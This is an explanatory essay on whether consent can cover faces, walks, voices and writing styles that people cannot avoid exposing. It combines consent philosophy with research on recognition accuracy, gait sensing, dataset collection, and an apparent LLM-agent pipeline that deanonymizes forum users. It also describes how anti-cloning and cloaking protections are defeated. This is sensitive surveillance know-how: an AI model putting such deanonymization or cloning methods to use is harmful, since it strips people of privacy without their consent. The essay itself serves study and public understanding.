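# Consent for data people cannot avoid exposing in everyday life

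## What does consent do, and which data can people not avoid exposing?

Consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Medicine, sexual ethics and property law all rely on it. Since the 1970s, regulators have also based much of data protection on it: a company asks before collecting facts about someone, and the person agrees or refuses. But people expose some data whenever they leave the house or join a conversation, mainly their faces, voices, ways of walking and habits of writing. Companies and public bodies now collect this data in bulk, train artificial intelligence (AI) models on it, and use it to recognise or imitate the people it came from. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether consent can still make the collection and use of such data permissible.

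### Consent as a waiver

On the standard account, each person has a claim against others that they not cut her open, enter her house or drive off in her car, and consent waives that claim. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) likewise defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. Whether the owner agreed determines whether entering a house is a dinner visit or a trespass, and whether taking a car is borrowing or theft. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this effect "moral magic", a phrase that *When User Consent Fails* (Grover, 2025) applies to data.

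Surgery is the usual example, and one old case shows that consent to one procedure does not cover another. In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach complaint, and the doctors found a lump. By her account, she agreed to an examination under ether to identify the lump but told them there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene followed, and she lost some of her fingers. The doctors contradicted her story, but the Court of Appeals of New York took it as true for the purposes of the appeal in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). The court held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, because it is for each sane adult to decide "what shall be done with his own body". She still lost, because the court blamed the surgeons and she had sued the hospital. Her testimony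 about the night before the examination also bears on data. She said she had worried because the preparations looked like those for an operation, and the nurse told her that the preparation was the same for an examination.

Saying yes does not waive anything unless the consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives three conditions for validity: the person must be competent to decide, informed, and free to refuse. Competence depends on the decision. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, someone with dementia may be able to decide whether to let a neighbour in but not whether to have major surgery.

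Writers disagree more about how much a person must know. Many writers on medical ethics think patients must understand the risks. Millum and Bromwich require less. They say a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Some agreements fail even this test. If a doctor asks to "draw your blood" and the patient thinks the doctor wants to sketch it, his yes permits nothing, because they do not share an understanding of what the doctor will do.

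Consent given under threat is not free, but writers disagree about whether people with no good alternative can consent freely. Some call a poor patient's consent involuntary if he can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply: a rich patient who must take a nasty drug or die has no decent alternative either, yet nobody thinks her doctor wrongs her by prescribing it. One possible solution is that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options. This would apply to an employer who tells existing staff to scan their faces or leave.

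Consent is also specific. A patient who lets her doctor take blood has not agreed to let anyone else take it, or to let the doctor touch her in other ways. In medical research, at least, people can also take consent back. *The Nuremberg Code*, the rules for experiments on humans that followed the trial of Nazi doctors, let subjects stop once continuing seemed impossible to them. Current practice lets them withdraw at any point, for any reason.

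The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998) adds two further conditions. The content of the agreement must be permissible; most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. The person must also intend to consent, which creates a problem, discussed below, for inferring consent from ordinary behaviour.

### Signals that are costly to hide

An unavoidably exposed signal is a trait that others can perceive whenever a person takes part in ordinary life, and that is hard or impossible to hide. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, writing about medicine, said that he can always move house if his architect ignores his wishes, but "I cannot move from my body." Some traits are harder to hide than others, so exposure is a matter of degree.

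The face is probably the hardest feature to hide. A mask and dark glasses cover it cheaply, but the wearer will struggle to serve customers, pass a border desk or chat with a neighbour, and will draw looks in most streets. Gait comes next. Hardly anyone would mind if a stranger changed her walk, but no garment covers a walk completely, and keeping up a false one takes constant attention. It also seems reasonable to put gait first if physical difficulty matters more than social penalties.

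Voice ranks third, because people expose it only when they talk. A person can keep quiet on the bus and text instead of ringing, but a receptionist has to speak to keep the job. Writing style is the easiest of the four to hide. Much of ordinary life requires no public writing, and someone who has to publish a text can use software to reword it, though whoever runs the software will see the original. The order varies from person to person (a pronounced limp is harder to disguise than an average walk), and it does not measure how accurately software can recognise people by each signal.

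Writing also differs from the other three because people partly choose it. Someone who posts a complaint online chooses the subject, the words and the place, and may use a false name. But they mostly do not choose their style, such as how long their sentences run, where they put commas, whether they write "although" or "though", and which words they always misspell. Stylometry uses measurable habits like these to infer who wrote a text or facts about the writer. Writers can change a habit once they notice it, but it is hard to notice dozens of habits and keep watch over them while trying to say something.

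### Four acts inside the word "use"

People speak of a company "using" a face or a voice, and the verb covers four quite different acts.

The mildest act is perceiving the signal, such as seeing a face or hearing a voice, and it may need no consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a doctor who examines a patient's testicles without permission, which is a serious wrong, with one who looks hard at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk, which might not violate informed consent.

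Recording a person makes a copy that can outlast the moment and reach people who were never there. An AI model is a program trained on many such copies by adjusting its internal numbers until it fits them. Each person's contribution is lost among the others, and nobody at the company ever has to look at it.

Identification and imitation both target a particular person. To identify someone, software usually converts a sample of their face, voice or walk into a biometric template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two samples from the same person. It then searches a database of many people for a match. Verification is the narrower task of checking one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. To imitate someone, software produces new speech, images or text that pass for theirs.

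Consent to one of these acts is not consent to the next. Under the blood-draw rule, permission covers the act that both sides understood, plus whatever is part of doing it. Consent to a later act can therefore include an earlier one. An actor who agrees that a studio may build a copy of her voice has agreed to the recording sessions, since the studio cannot build the copy without them. But someone who sent holiday pictures to a photo site so that her friends could see them agreed only to copies on the site's computers and to her friends' looking. Unless the site made it plain, neither side understood her to be agreeing to face-recognition training. The nurse's remark to Schloendorff applies here too, because the preparation is the same in every case, and a person who poses for a photograph cannot tell from the camera which act will follow.

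### Silence as consent

Most people never say yes or no to the later acts, so anyone who wants to justify those acts by consent has to infer it from what people did or failed to do. Political philosophers have faced a similar problem with governments, since few citizens have ever promised to obey the state. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke answered that people consent tacitly by enjoying what the state provides, whether by owning land, lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". But the obligation ends when the enjoyment ends, and it never makes the traveller a member of the society. So even on Locke's terms, a person who consents by walking down a road stops consenting when she leaves it, though a recording of her still exists.

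In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume replied that implied consent makes sense only where a man believes the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to leave, and who does not freely accept the captain's authority by staying. Hume still called consent "the best and most sacred of any" foundation for government, but thought it so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well.

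The fullest modern treatment is by the American philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. He agrees that silence can be real consent. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will move to Tuesday at eight, asks for objections and hears none; the members have agreed. For silence to count in this way, he argues, five things must hold:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
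2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for the person.

The chairman would break the fourth condition if members could object only by doing a back handspring, and the fifth if he had objectors dismissed and jailed. Members' nervousness about speaking up would break neither. Locke's traveller meets almost none of the general tests of consent, because nobody has asked him anything. Teaching notes on Locke from Pomona College give a more everyday example, in which a person would have to stop going to the grocery store to withhold consent.

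Critics have challenged both parts of this view. Joseph Tussman argued that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary, and that to think otherwise confuses convenience with necessity. Simmons answers that a person who emigrates must leave behind family, friends and home, which for most people is a small disaster rather than an inconvenience. He concedes that his fifth condition is the more debatable one. Another objection concerns intention. According to the web page *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz held that consent requires only the belief that one's behaviour will change what others may do. On this view, visitors who enter a park after reading that its rules bind everyone inside have consented, even if they did not enter in order to consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by arguing, as a lawyer might, that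 tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which the person can rebut.

Raz's version would give a camera notice more force than Simmons's does. It helps much less on a street with no notice, or where the sign mentions security but the recordings go to train a model. Under Davis's version, people need some way to rebut the presumption. When people cannot avoid exposing a signal, objecting through their behaviour means hiding it, so objecting is as burdensome as hiding.

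An act without consent is not necessarily wrong. Simmons allows that Locke's traveller may owe the state something out of fairness or gratitude, but he objects to Locke calling this consent. Similarly, someone may have a good reason to record a street without asking, but should then defend the recording by that reason.

An opt-in rule lets an organisation use a person's data only after they say yes, while an opt-out rule treats silence as permission until they say no. Some countries use an opt-out rule for organ donation. Defenders say this respects people's choices so long as saying no stays easy. Critics call such "presumed consent" a fiction. By Simmons's conditions, an opt-out rule can yield real consent only from people who know about it, have time to respond and can do so without much trouble.

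The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data, and its rules are stricter when that basis is consent. Under the *GDPR Recitals* (2016), silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance do not count as consent, and a request that covers several purposes needs consent for all of them. Website practice falls well short of these rules. Grover reviewed four audits of the pop-ups in which websites ask to store tracking files, or cookies. Depending on the audit, between 10% and 78% of sites that offered a choice assumed consent before the visitor had answered, and in recent audits 65% set cookies after the visitor had refused.

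### A teacher's day

Helen teaches geography at a secondary school. She is invented, but nothing in her day is unusual.

At half past seven Helen walks to the bus. Two doorbell cameras on her street record her face and her walk, and the camera on the bus records both again. The neighbours who own the doorbells could have asked for her consent, though it would have been awkward, but the company that stores their videos has no way to reach her. A notice by the bus door tells her about the camera but doesn't ask for her consent, and her alternative is to walk for an hour past more cameras. Two seats ahead, a fourteen-year-old boy is filming his friend, and his video captures Helen's face and voice as she talks on the phone in the background. Only he is in a position to ask her. Helen is a bystander here, a person whose data someone else's device or account captures.

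At ten, a photographer takes the class photo of Helen and twenty-eight pupils. Nobody will have a better chance to ask for consent that day, because the school knows every name and has had weeks to send out forms. Parents signed for the pupils, who are too young to decide for themselves, and Helen signed a staff form that covers the school newsletter and website.

At four she has a video call with a pupil's parents, which exposes her face and voice for forty minutes. The company that runs the platform asked for her consent in terms she accepted during her first week. The school holds all its meetings there, so refusing would have meant giving up part of her job. One of the parents is using an AI assistant to record and transcribe the call. He forgot to ask her permission, which would have taken ten seconds at the start.

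That evening, under the name oxbow_lake, she posts on a teachers' forum about marking. She chose the topic, the forum and the name, but not her habit of starting sentences with "Mind you", which her colleagues would recognise at once. When she registered, the forum's owner could have asked whether she would let others train models on her posts. A company that scrapes the forum, copying its pages automatically and in bulk, could at least message her username, if it were willing to write to every member.

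Around nine, a pupil's father posts the class photo on his public social media page. The form he signed covered only his own son. Anyone who copies the photo from there gets twenty-nine faces and no names. They could ask the father to pass on a request. To ask Helen directly, they would first have to find out who she is, most likely by running her face through a search.

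## What can software learn from a face, a walk, a voice or a piece of writing?

To identify Helen from the class photo, someone would crop out her face and run it through recognition software, which may never have processed a picture of her before. The steps are nearly the same for a recording of her voice or her walk. Identifying her from her writing requires a different method, though the same arithmetic applies to its errors.

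### From sample to match

Recognition software relies on a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. Engineers train it on photos of many people, each labelled with a name or number. Whenever the network produces very different outputs for two photos of the same person, or similar outputs for photos of two different people, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to correct this. After millions of corrections, the network produces similar outputs for similar faces, including those of people who were not in the training photos. The output is the biometric template, usually a few hundred numbers long.

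Suppose a template had only three numbers. The photo on Helen's staff card might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), her face in the class photo (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and a stranger's face (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The distance between Helen's two templates is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. The distance between her staff card template and the stranger's is √(0.8² + 0.8² + 0.1²), or about 1.14. The software reports a match whenever the distance falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it matches Helen's two photos to each other but doesn't match her staff card to the stranger.

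In practice, two photos of one woman in different light can produce templates that are further apart than those of two sisters. A loose threshold therefore produces more false matches, and a strict one misses more true matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of recognition software. On a report card for a fingerprint program, NIST explains that every threshold has its own balance of false alarms and misses, so no single figure can describe accuracy. A claim that a system is "99% accurate" omits most of what a buyer or a person in the database would need to know.

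### Searching ten million people

Take a face program with a false match rate of one in a million. Given photos of two different people, it wrongly reports a match once in a million comparisons. That is excellent for unlocking a phone, where a thief's face meets only the owner's template. But identification compares one face with every template on file. With ten million people in the database, the average number of false matches per search is

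10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

The chance of a search with no false match is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The search will return about ten strangers whether or not Helen is in the database, and if she is, her record will probably come up too. Looking at the closest match first helps if she is in the database, because her own photo will usually score best, but otherwise the closest match is the stranger who looks most like her.

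An operator can tighten the threshold until the false match rate is one in a billion, which gives one false match per hundred searches of a database of 10 million faces, but the software will then miss more true matches. The best threshold depends on the use. Detectives with one photo of a murderer may prefer ten wrong names and a week of checking to no name at all. A railway station that scans everybody needs a much lower false match rate. If it compares 50,000 passengers a day with a watchlist of 10,000 people, it makes 500 million comparisons, and at a rate of one in a million it stops 500 people a day by mistake.

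The calculation also assumes that the strangers are a representative mix of people. False matches are more common between relatives and between people of the same age, sex and ethnic origin, so a database full of people like Helen would return more than ten false matches.

### Faces

NIST's main test of searching is about as large as the imagined one. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a set of 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that sells recognition systems to governments, announced that its program had come first in every type of police-mugshot search, including one against 12 million people. It also said that its errors on visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement is a sales document and gives no error rates.

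Older and weaker programs give a better idea of what is easy to get. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives the miss rate of the Japanese company NEC as 0.15%, or about one search in 670, at a fixed false positive rate. More than 350 programs have entered NIST's separate test of one-to-one comparison, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The one in 112th place on border photos missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. So a company using the 112th-best program could still expect to find Helen about 99 times in 100, along with her ten strangers.

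Those figures come from photos in which people mostly stood still and faced a camera. The software would do worse on doorbell footage of Helen taken from above in the rain, but the class photo is close to test conditions. NIST (2021) found that misses rise as the time between two photos grows. But the agency has a separate category for mugshots taken at least twelve years apart, and developers compete in it, which suggests that an old photo remains useful for a long time.

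### Voices

Speaker recognition follows the same steps. A network turns a few seconds of speech into a voiceprint. The voiceprint depends mostly on the speaker and little on the words, because the training clips contain different sentences from each speaker. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the miss rate. By 2020, the best systems had an equal error rate below 1% on VoxCeleb, a public collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube.

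A bank can use software with a 1% error rate to check a caller who has also given a password. That rate is far too high for searching a database of ten million voices, where it would produce 100,000 false matches. A searcher would have to set a much stricter threshold or shrink the database. Among the eighty staff of Helen's school, the same rate gives fewer than one false match per search on average, so anyone who already knows where she works can pick out her voice with software that is too inaccurate to search the whole country.

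Imitating a voice takes very little audio. Many cloning systems pass a voiceprint, or the recording itself, to a speech generator along with the text to be spoken. The generator has already learned from thousands of other people how voices vary, so it needs no training on the person it imitates. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which worked from a three-second recording, and in March 2024 OpenAI said that its Voice Engine needed fifteen seconds. The boy's video probably captured that much of Helen's phone call on the bus, and the call with the parents lasted forty minutes. Unlike identification, imitation doesn't require somebody to already hold a voiceprint with her name on it.

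### Walks

Gait recognition software usually cuts the walker's outline out of each video frame, and a neural network turns the series of outlines into a template. The outline shows build and clothing as well as movement, so the software may recognise people partly by features such as broad shoulders.

Sellers and researchers have proposed replacing street cameras with thermal cameras, depth cameras, laser scanners (lidar), radar or WiFi, arguing that these protect privacy better. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim by recording 199 paid volunteers with eight kinds of sensor, from four positions, as they crossed a laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The volunteers walked normally, hurried, wore a backpack, carried a crate of bottles and went through a turnstile. Two of the eight sensors used WiFi, each logging in a different way how a moving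 body disturbs the radio waves between a router and the devices connected to it.

In the first test, the researchers trained recognition programs on most of each person's walks from one session and tested the programs on the rest. In the second, they used 64 volunteers who had come back months later, and tested the programs on a session not used in training. The table gives the best result for each sensor across all the programs and positions. Guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

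| Sensor | Same session | Different session |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Depth camera | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| Video camera | 100.0% | 73.2% |
| Thermal camera (long-wave infrared) | 100.0% | 71.7% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| Radar | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| WiFi (channel state information) | 99.6% | 2.1% |
| WiFi (beamforming feedback) | 99.3% | 1.2% |

The second column matters more for a street, where people change their clothes from day to day. Most earlier datasets held only one session per person, so their high scores may partly reflect the shoes and room of that day. Todt and colleagues suspect this happened with radar and WiFi, whose programs failed to separate the person from the session. Lidar, depth and thermal sensors kept much of their accuracy, and the depth camera often beat ordinary video by more than ten percentage points from the two positions side-on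 to the walker. Once software has extracted a silhouette, the type of sensor makes little difference, so a city that replaces its cameras with depth sensors gains little protection against gait recognition.

Besides identifying the walkers, programs guessed their gender correctly up to 99.7% of the time from depth or lidar data, and up to 79% of the time from WiFi. Using lidar, they placed people in the correct one of five height bands up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They could not predict age, but the volunteers were aged 18 to 34 and nearly all were students.

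These results may not hold in a city. The volunteers were able-bodied, avoided heels and loose clothes, and walked alone. The programs also had to choose only among 199 known people, and the test did not measure how often they would match a stranger to one of them. Recognition across sessions may well improve, though, because hardly any earlier dataset had let developers train for it.

WiFi sensors have much more trouble identifying people by their walk when several people walk at once. For *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) used cheap ESP32 sensors to record ten people, alone and in groups, in a laboratory and a classroom. Each walker disturbs the same radio waves, so software has to separate their effects before it can recognise anyone. Six separation methods reached 39% to 56% accuracy, and the measurements for different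 people overlapped by 97% to 99%. Because all six did about equally badly, the researchers blame the hardware. The ten-person condition was also easier than it sounds, since one person walked while nine sat.

Better equipment identifies people more accurately when they walk one at a time. Bhat, Karnaukh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sub-6 GHz*, used off-the-shelf WiFi devices at a higher frequency, 60 GHz, and told 20 people apart with 91.2% accuracy on average in a single indoor setting. They appear to have split their clips by proportion, not by day, so their figure belongs in the same-session column. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XGait*, used sound to record the walks of 27 people. A loudspeaker played a steady 19 kHz tone, which most adults cannot hear, and microphones picked up the echoes from the walkers' bodies.

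On this evidence, WiFi can tell people apart if they walk one at a time through a room where the system has recently recorded them. That would not identify Helen in a crowd at the bus stop, but it might work in a small office. A camera is visible, but nobody can tell by looking at a router whether it also measures the people walking past.

### Writing

Helen's forum name, oxbow_lake, protects her mainly because finding out who she is would take more trouble than anyone would go to. This is called practical obscurity: facts about a person could be linked, but doing so takes too much effort. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much of this protection remains now that large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, can read the posts.

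Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, which told the researchers who they were. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An agent, a language model that can search the web and carry out many steps by itself, then tried to name each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of people it named correctly, was 67%. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

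The second experiment ran the other way, from a known person to an unknown account. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, a pipeline looked for the owner among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It worked in four steps:

1. A language model turned each account's posts into a short biography.
2. A search program picked the 100 accounts whose biographies were most similar to the profile.
3. One language model chose the best of these or gave up, and a stronger model checked the choice.
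4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the pipeline discarded answers below a threshold.

At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. A method from the 2000s that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews reached only 0.1% when adapted to 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. Similarity search without the reasoning steps reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from language models comparing the candidates with each other. Adding more candidates lowered recall only moderately. At 90% precision, it fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

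Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most. Someone who links a LinkedIn page to an account is not trying to hide, and probably mentions the same employer in both places. Success rates were lower in harder tests. When the researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them, recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. They also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent offered eleven names, two of which the transcripts contradicted. The other nine look right, but confirming them would require asking the scientists.

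The false match problem returns here in another form. Often the person behind an account is not among the candidates at all, and then any name is wrong. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match to find, T the rate at which the system finds it, M the rate at which it names someone else instead, and F the rate at which it names anyone for an account with no match. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

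When few accounts have a match (π is small), precision depends heavily on F, the rate at which the method wrongly matches accounts that have none. Lermen and colleagues report at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. That looks too confident, because it requires an F of about one in a million, and they had only 5,000 accounts without a match to measure it on. If F were really one in 5,000, precision at that recall would be about 4%. The finding for people who do have a match is much firmer than the claim that the method can search a whole site for the few who do.

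### What people write and how they write it

For identifying a stranger, at least, the content of their writing matters more than its style, which people mostly do not choose. Lermen and colleagues identified people mainly from what they had said, such as where they had worked or studied. Other researchers have shown that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts.

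Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, came closer to testing style. Their software measured each news article's sentence length, punctuation, variety of words and other habits, and a language model compared the results with a profile of each journalist. The easiest test had one suspect, who had written half of the articles. With 500 earlier articles by the suspect, the software scored 0.827 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, where guessing scores about 0.5. With ten earlier articles the score was 0.674, and with ten suspects instead of one it fell to 0.363. When the software had no suspect and had to search for the author, its first choice was right 7.8% of the time, even with a ready-made database of journalists. Style can support a suspicion if there is plenty of text to compare, but it is a poor way to find an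 author without a suspect.

Scientific journals often hide authors' names from reviewers, but software can sometimes work out who wrote a paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether language models could pick a paper's author from five researchers in the same field, given only the title and abstract. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would give 20%, so the graduate researchers' score is oddly low, though this may be partly bad luck because each judged only five papers. Chance is therefore a fairer comparison for the model, which was right about twice as often.

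Topic explains much of the model's success. When the four wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, its shortlist of about two names included the true author 84% of the time. When they were experts on similar problems, the figure fell to 62% or 52%, depending on how Gloire and Mitra found the experts. They attribute the remaining success to how researchers frame problems, but abstracts are in the authors' own words, so some of it could be writing style.

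Helen's "Mind you" would be less useful to a stranger's software than the rest of her posts, in which she has mentioned that she teaches geography, complained about a particular exam board and described a bus journey that would take an hour on foot. She chose to post each of those facts, but each time she had no way to see what they would reveal together. In the film experiment, at 90% precision, the software found 3.1% of people who had mentioned one of the same films in both halves of their comments, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

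### Can people hide?

On Simmons's account, silence counts as consent only where objecting is reasonably easy. If hiding were easy and reliable, one could argue that people who do not hide have accepted the risk. So it matters whether the tools for hiding work.

The best-known tool for protecting faces from recognition is Fawkes, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020. It changes the pixels of a photo so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to move the photo's template towards someone else's. If someone builds a record of Helen from these "cloaked" photos, an ordinary picture of her in the street won't match it. In its developers' tests, Fawkes defeated the face-recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii every time.

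A person cloaks a photo against the networks that exist that day, but anyone who copies it can keep it for years and try each new network on it until one succeeds. The person cannot alter that copy. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, a 2021 paper by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, describes this problem and shows that a collector could wait for better networks, which recognised people despite the cloaks, or train a network on cloaked pictures so that it learned to ignore them. Cloaking also does nothing for photos that other people post, such as the one on the pupil's father's page.

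Protection against voice cloning can also be weakened. AntiFake, which researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented in 2023, adds faint noise to a recording so that a clone made from it sounds like somebody else. It worked more than 95% of the time in their tests. Other researchers later found that cleaning the recording before cloning it removes much of the protection.

Voice anonymisation goes further and replaces the speaker's voice with an artificial one, keeping the words. This protection should last longer because it discards the original voice instead of covering it with noise. But an attacker can run other people's recordings through the same tool and train a recogniser on the results. Tools that fool an ordinary recogniser do much worse against one trained this way. An artificial voice would also be little use to Helen on a call with parents who expect to hear their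 child's teacher.

Writers have the best prospects of avoiding identification, if style is all they need to hide. Zhang and Zhang had a language model rewrite the news articles and ran their software again. A plain paraphrase lowered the one-suspect score only from 0.827 to 0.762. When they told the model which habits had given the author away, the score fell to 0.561, not far above guessing. In the open search, the true author had been among the first three names 15.6% of the time, which fell to 3.5% with a plain paraphrase and 1.2% with the guided one. Their software had not been trained on rewritten articles, however, so an attacker who expected rewriting might recover some of the lost accuracy.

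Rewriting of this kind keeps the meaning, which Lermen and colleagues used to identify people. Their agent found two-thirds of its targets from summaries that another program wrote, with names and links removed. Helen could also leave out the exam board and the bus, but she would then have less and less to say on a forum for teachers. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like harmless summarising or ranking. They suggest, among other measures, that websites limit bulk downloads of their content, which Helen would have to leave to the forum's owner.

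## Did the people who built the datasets ask, and what does asking cost?

People can hardly hide these signals, so whoever collects them has to be the one to ask for consent. Recognition programs learned to tell strangers apart by training on large collections of other people's faces, voices and walks. University and company researchers built many of these collections and published papers describing how, so it is possible to check who asked.

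### From the studio to the web

The first collector of face images, Woodrow Bledsoe, used police mugshots. In 1964, with money from an undisclosed intelligence agency, he had a computer compare a suspect's photo with a book of them. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, surveyed 133 sets of face images made between 1976 and 2019. In the early decades, researchers who wanted new pictures had to recruit sitters and photographers, so the sets stayed small, with an average of 136 people in those made before 1996.

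FERET, the big dataset of the 1990s, had $6.5 million in funding from the US Department of Defense and NIST. Photographers took 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people in 15 sessions between 1993 and 1996, at about $460 a picture if all the money went on taking them. Papers from this period often mention that the sitters consented. For example, the subjects in a government test of commercial systems in 2000 were unpaid volunteers who had been told its purpose. Asking for consent added little to the cost because the sitters were already in the room.

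Governments also had pictures of people who were in no position to refuse. NIST's tests have used photos from Mexican visa applications. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, adds mugshots, people crossing the border and exploited children to the list. (Alice Xiang heads AI ethics at Sony.)

Programs that learned from studio pictures failed when the light changed or the subject turned her head. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contained more than 13,000 ordinary photos from the web, and many others copied the method. But a researcher who copies a photo from a website often doesn't know whom to ask, as with Helen's class photo. Raji and Fried write that consent became unmanageable at this point.

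Deep learning then raised the demand for pictures. In 2014 Facebook trained a program called DeepFace on four million of its users' photos, and it came close to human accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Researchers outside Facebook wanted datasets as large. Datasets made between 2007 and 2014 average about 46,000 images and later ones 2.6 million, though a few very large ones raise the second average. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, held a million photos of about 690,000 people from the photo site Flickr. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, held ten million images of nearly 100,000 people.

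Some collectors tried to limit the problem by copying only pictures of celebrities, but Microsoft's list of celebrities included journalists and academics. Others relied on Creative Commons licences, with which Flickr users let strangers reuse their photos. But these licences cover the photographer's copyright, and a photographer cannot consent on behalf of the person in the picture. Collectors did not always respect the photographer's terms either. Hanley, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, found that 69% of the MegaFace images had licences that ruled out commercial use, and that companies had obtained the set anyway.

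### Voices and walks

VoxCeleb, the best-known voice collection, grew out of a face collection. Researchers at the University of Oxford took a list of well-known people from VGGFace, an earlier set of web photos, and downloaded YouTube videos of them. One program checked that the lips on screen moved in time with the sound, and a face-recognition program then confirmed that the speaker was the right person. The first version, released in 2017, had over 100,000 clips of 1,251 speakers, and the second, in 2018, had more than a million clips of about 6,000. The researchers asked none of the speakers for consent, and because the process was fully automatic, they never had to contact any of them.

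People don't post videos of themselves walking past a fixed camera, so gait researchers got footage from the cameras instead. The largest such dataset recorded in the open is GREW. According to *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2022), it holds 128,671 walking sequences from 26,345 people, filmed by 882 cameras in public places. A table in *RealGait* (2022) has a column for whether the people filmed cooperated, and the entry for GREW is "No". *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Multi-hop Temporal Switch* (2022) describes another dataset, Gait3D, which covers 4,000 people filmed by 39 cameras in a large supermarket.

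Todt and colleagues object that the collectors of both datasets notified people only through signs, and they doubt that this made participation voluntary and informed. Their doubt seems right, because a supermarket shopper who read the sign could refuse only by leaving without her food, as in Pomona College's grocery-store example.

### Billions of images at once

The builders of MS-Celeb-1M at least started from a list of names, while builders of the newest sets copy whatever images they find on the web. DataComp CommonPool, released in April 2023, has 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators took the image addresses from copies of the web that Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, made between 2014 and 2022. They publish a table of addresses and captions, and users run a script to fetch the images from the original websites. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller subsets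 2.2 million times when Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited it in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

Nobody can look through 12.8 billion pictures, so Hong and colleagues worked with a random sample of 12.8 million, or 0.1%. The curators had run a face detector over the whole set, and the script blurs every face it found unless the user switches blurring off. To see what the detector had missed, the auditors took 100,000 random images and ran Amazon's detector on them as well. In 1,445 images, only Amazon's program found a face. The auditors checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854 (most of the others were drawings or false alarms). Scaling up gives

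854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images,

with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a lower bound, because both detectors may have missed some faces. Most of the faces were small, under 400 pixels in area, which is about 20 by 20, so many of them would be useless for recognition. In 48 of the 854 the face clearly belonged to a child under 13, which would mean about six million such images in the full set.

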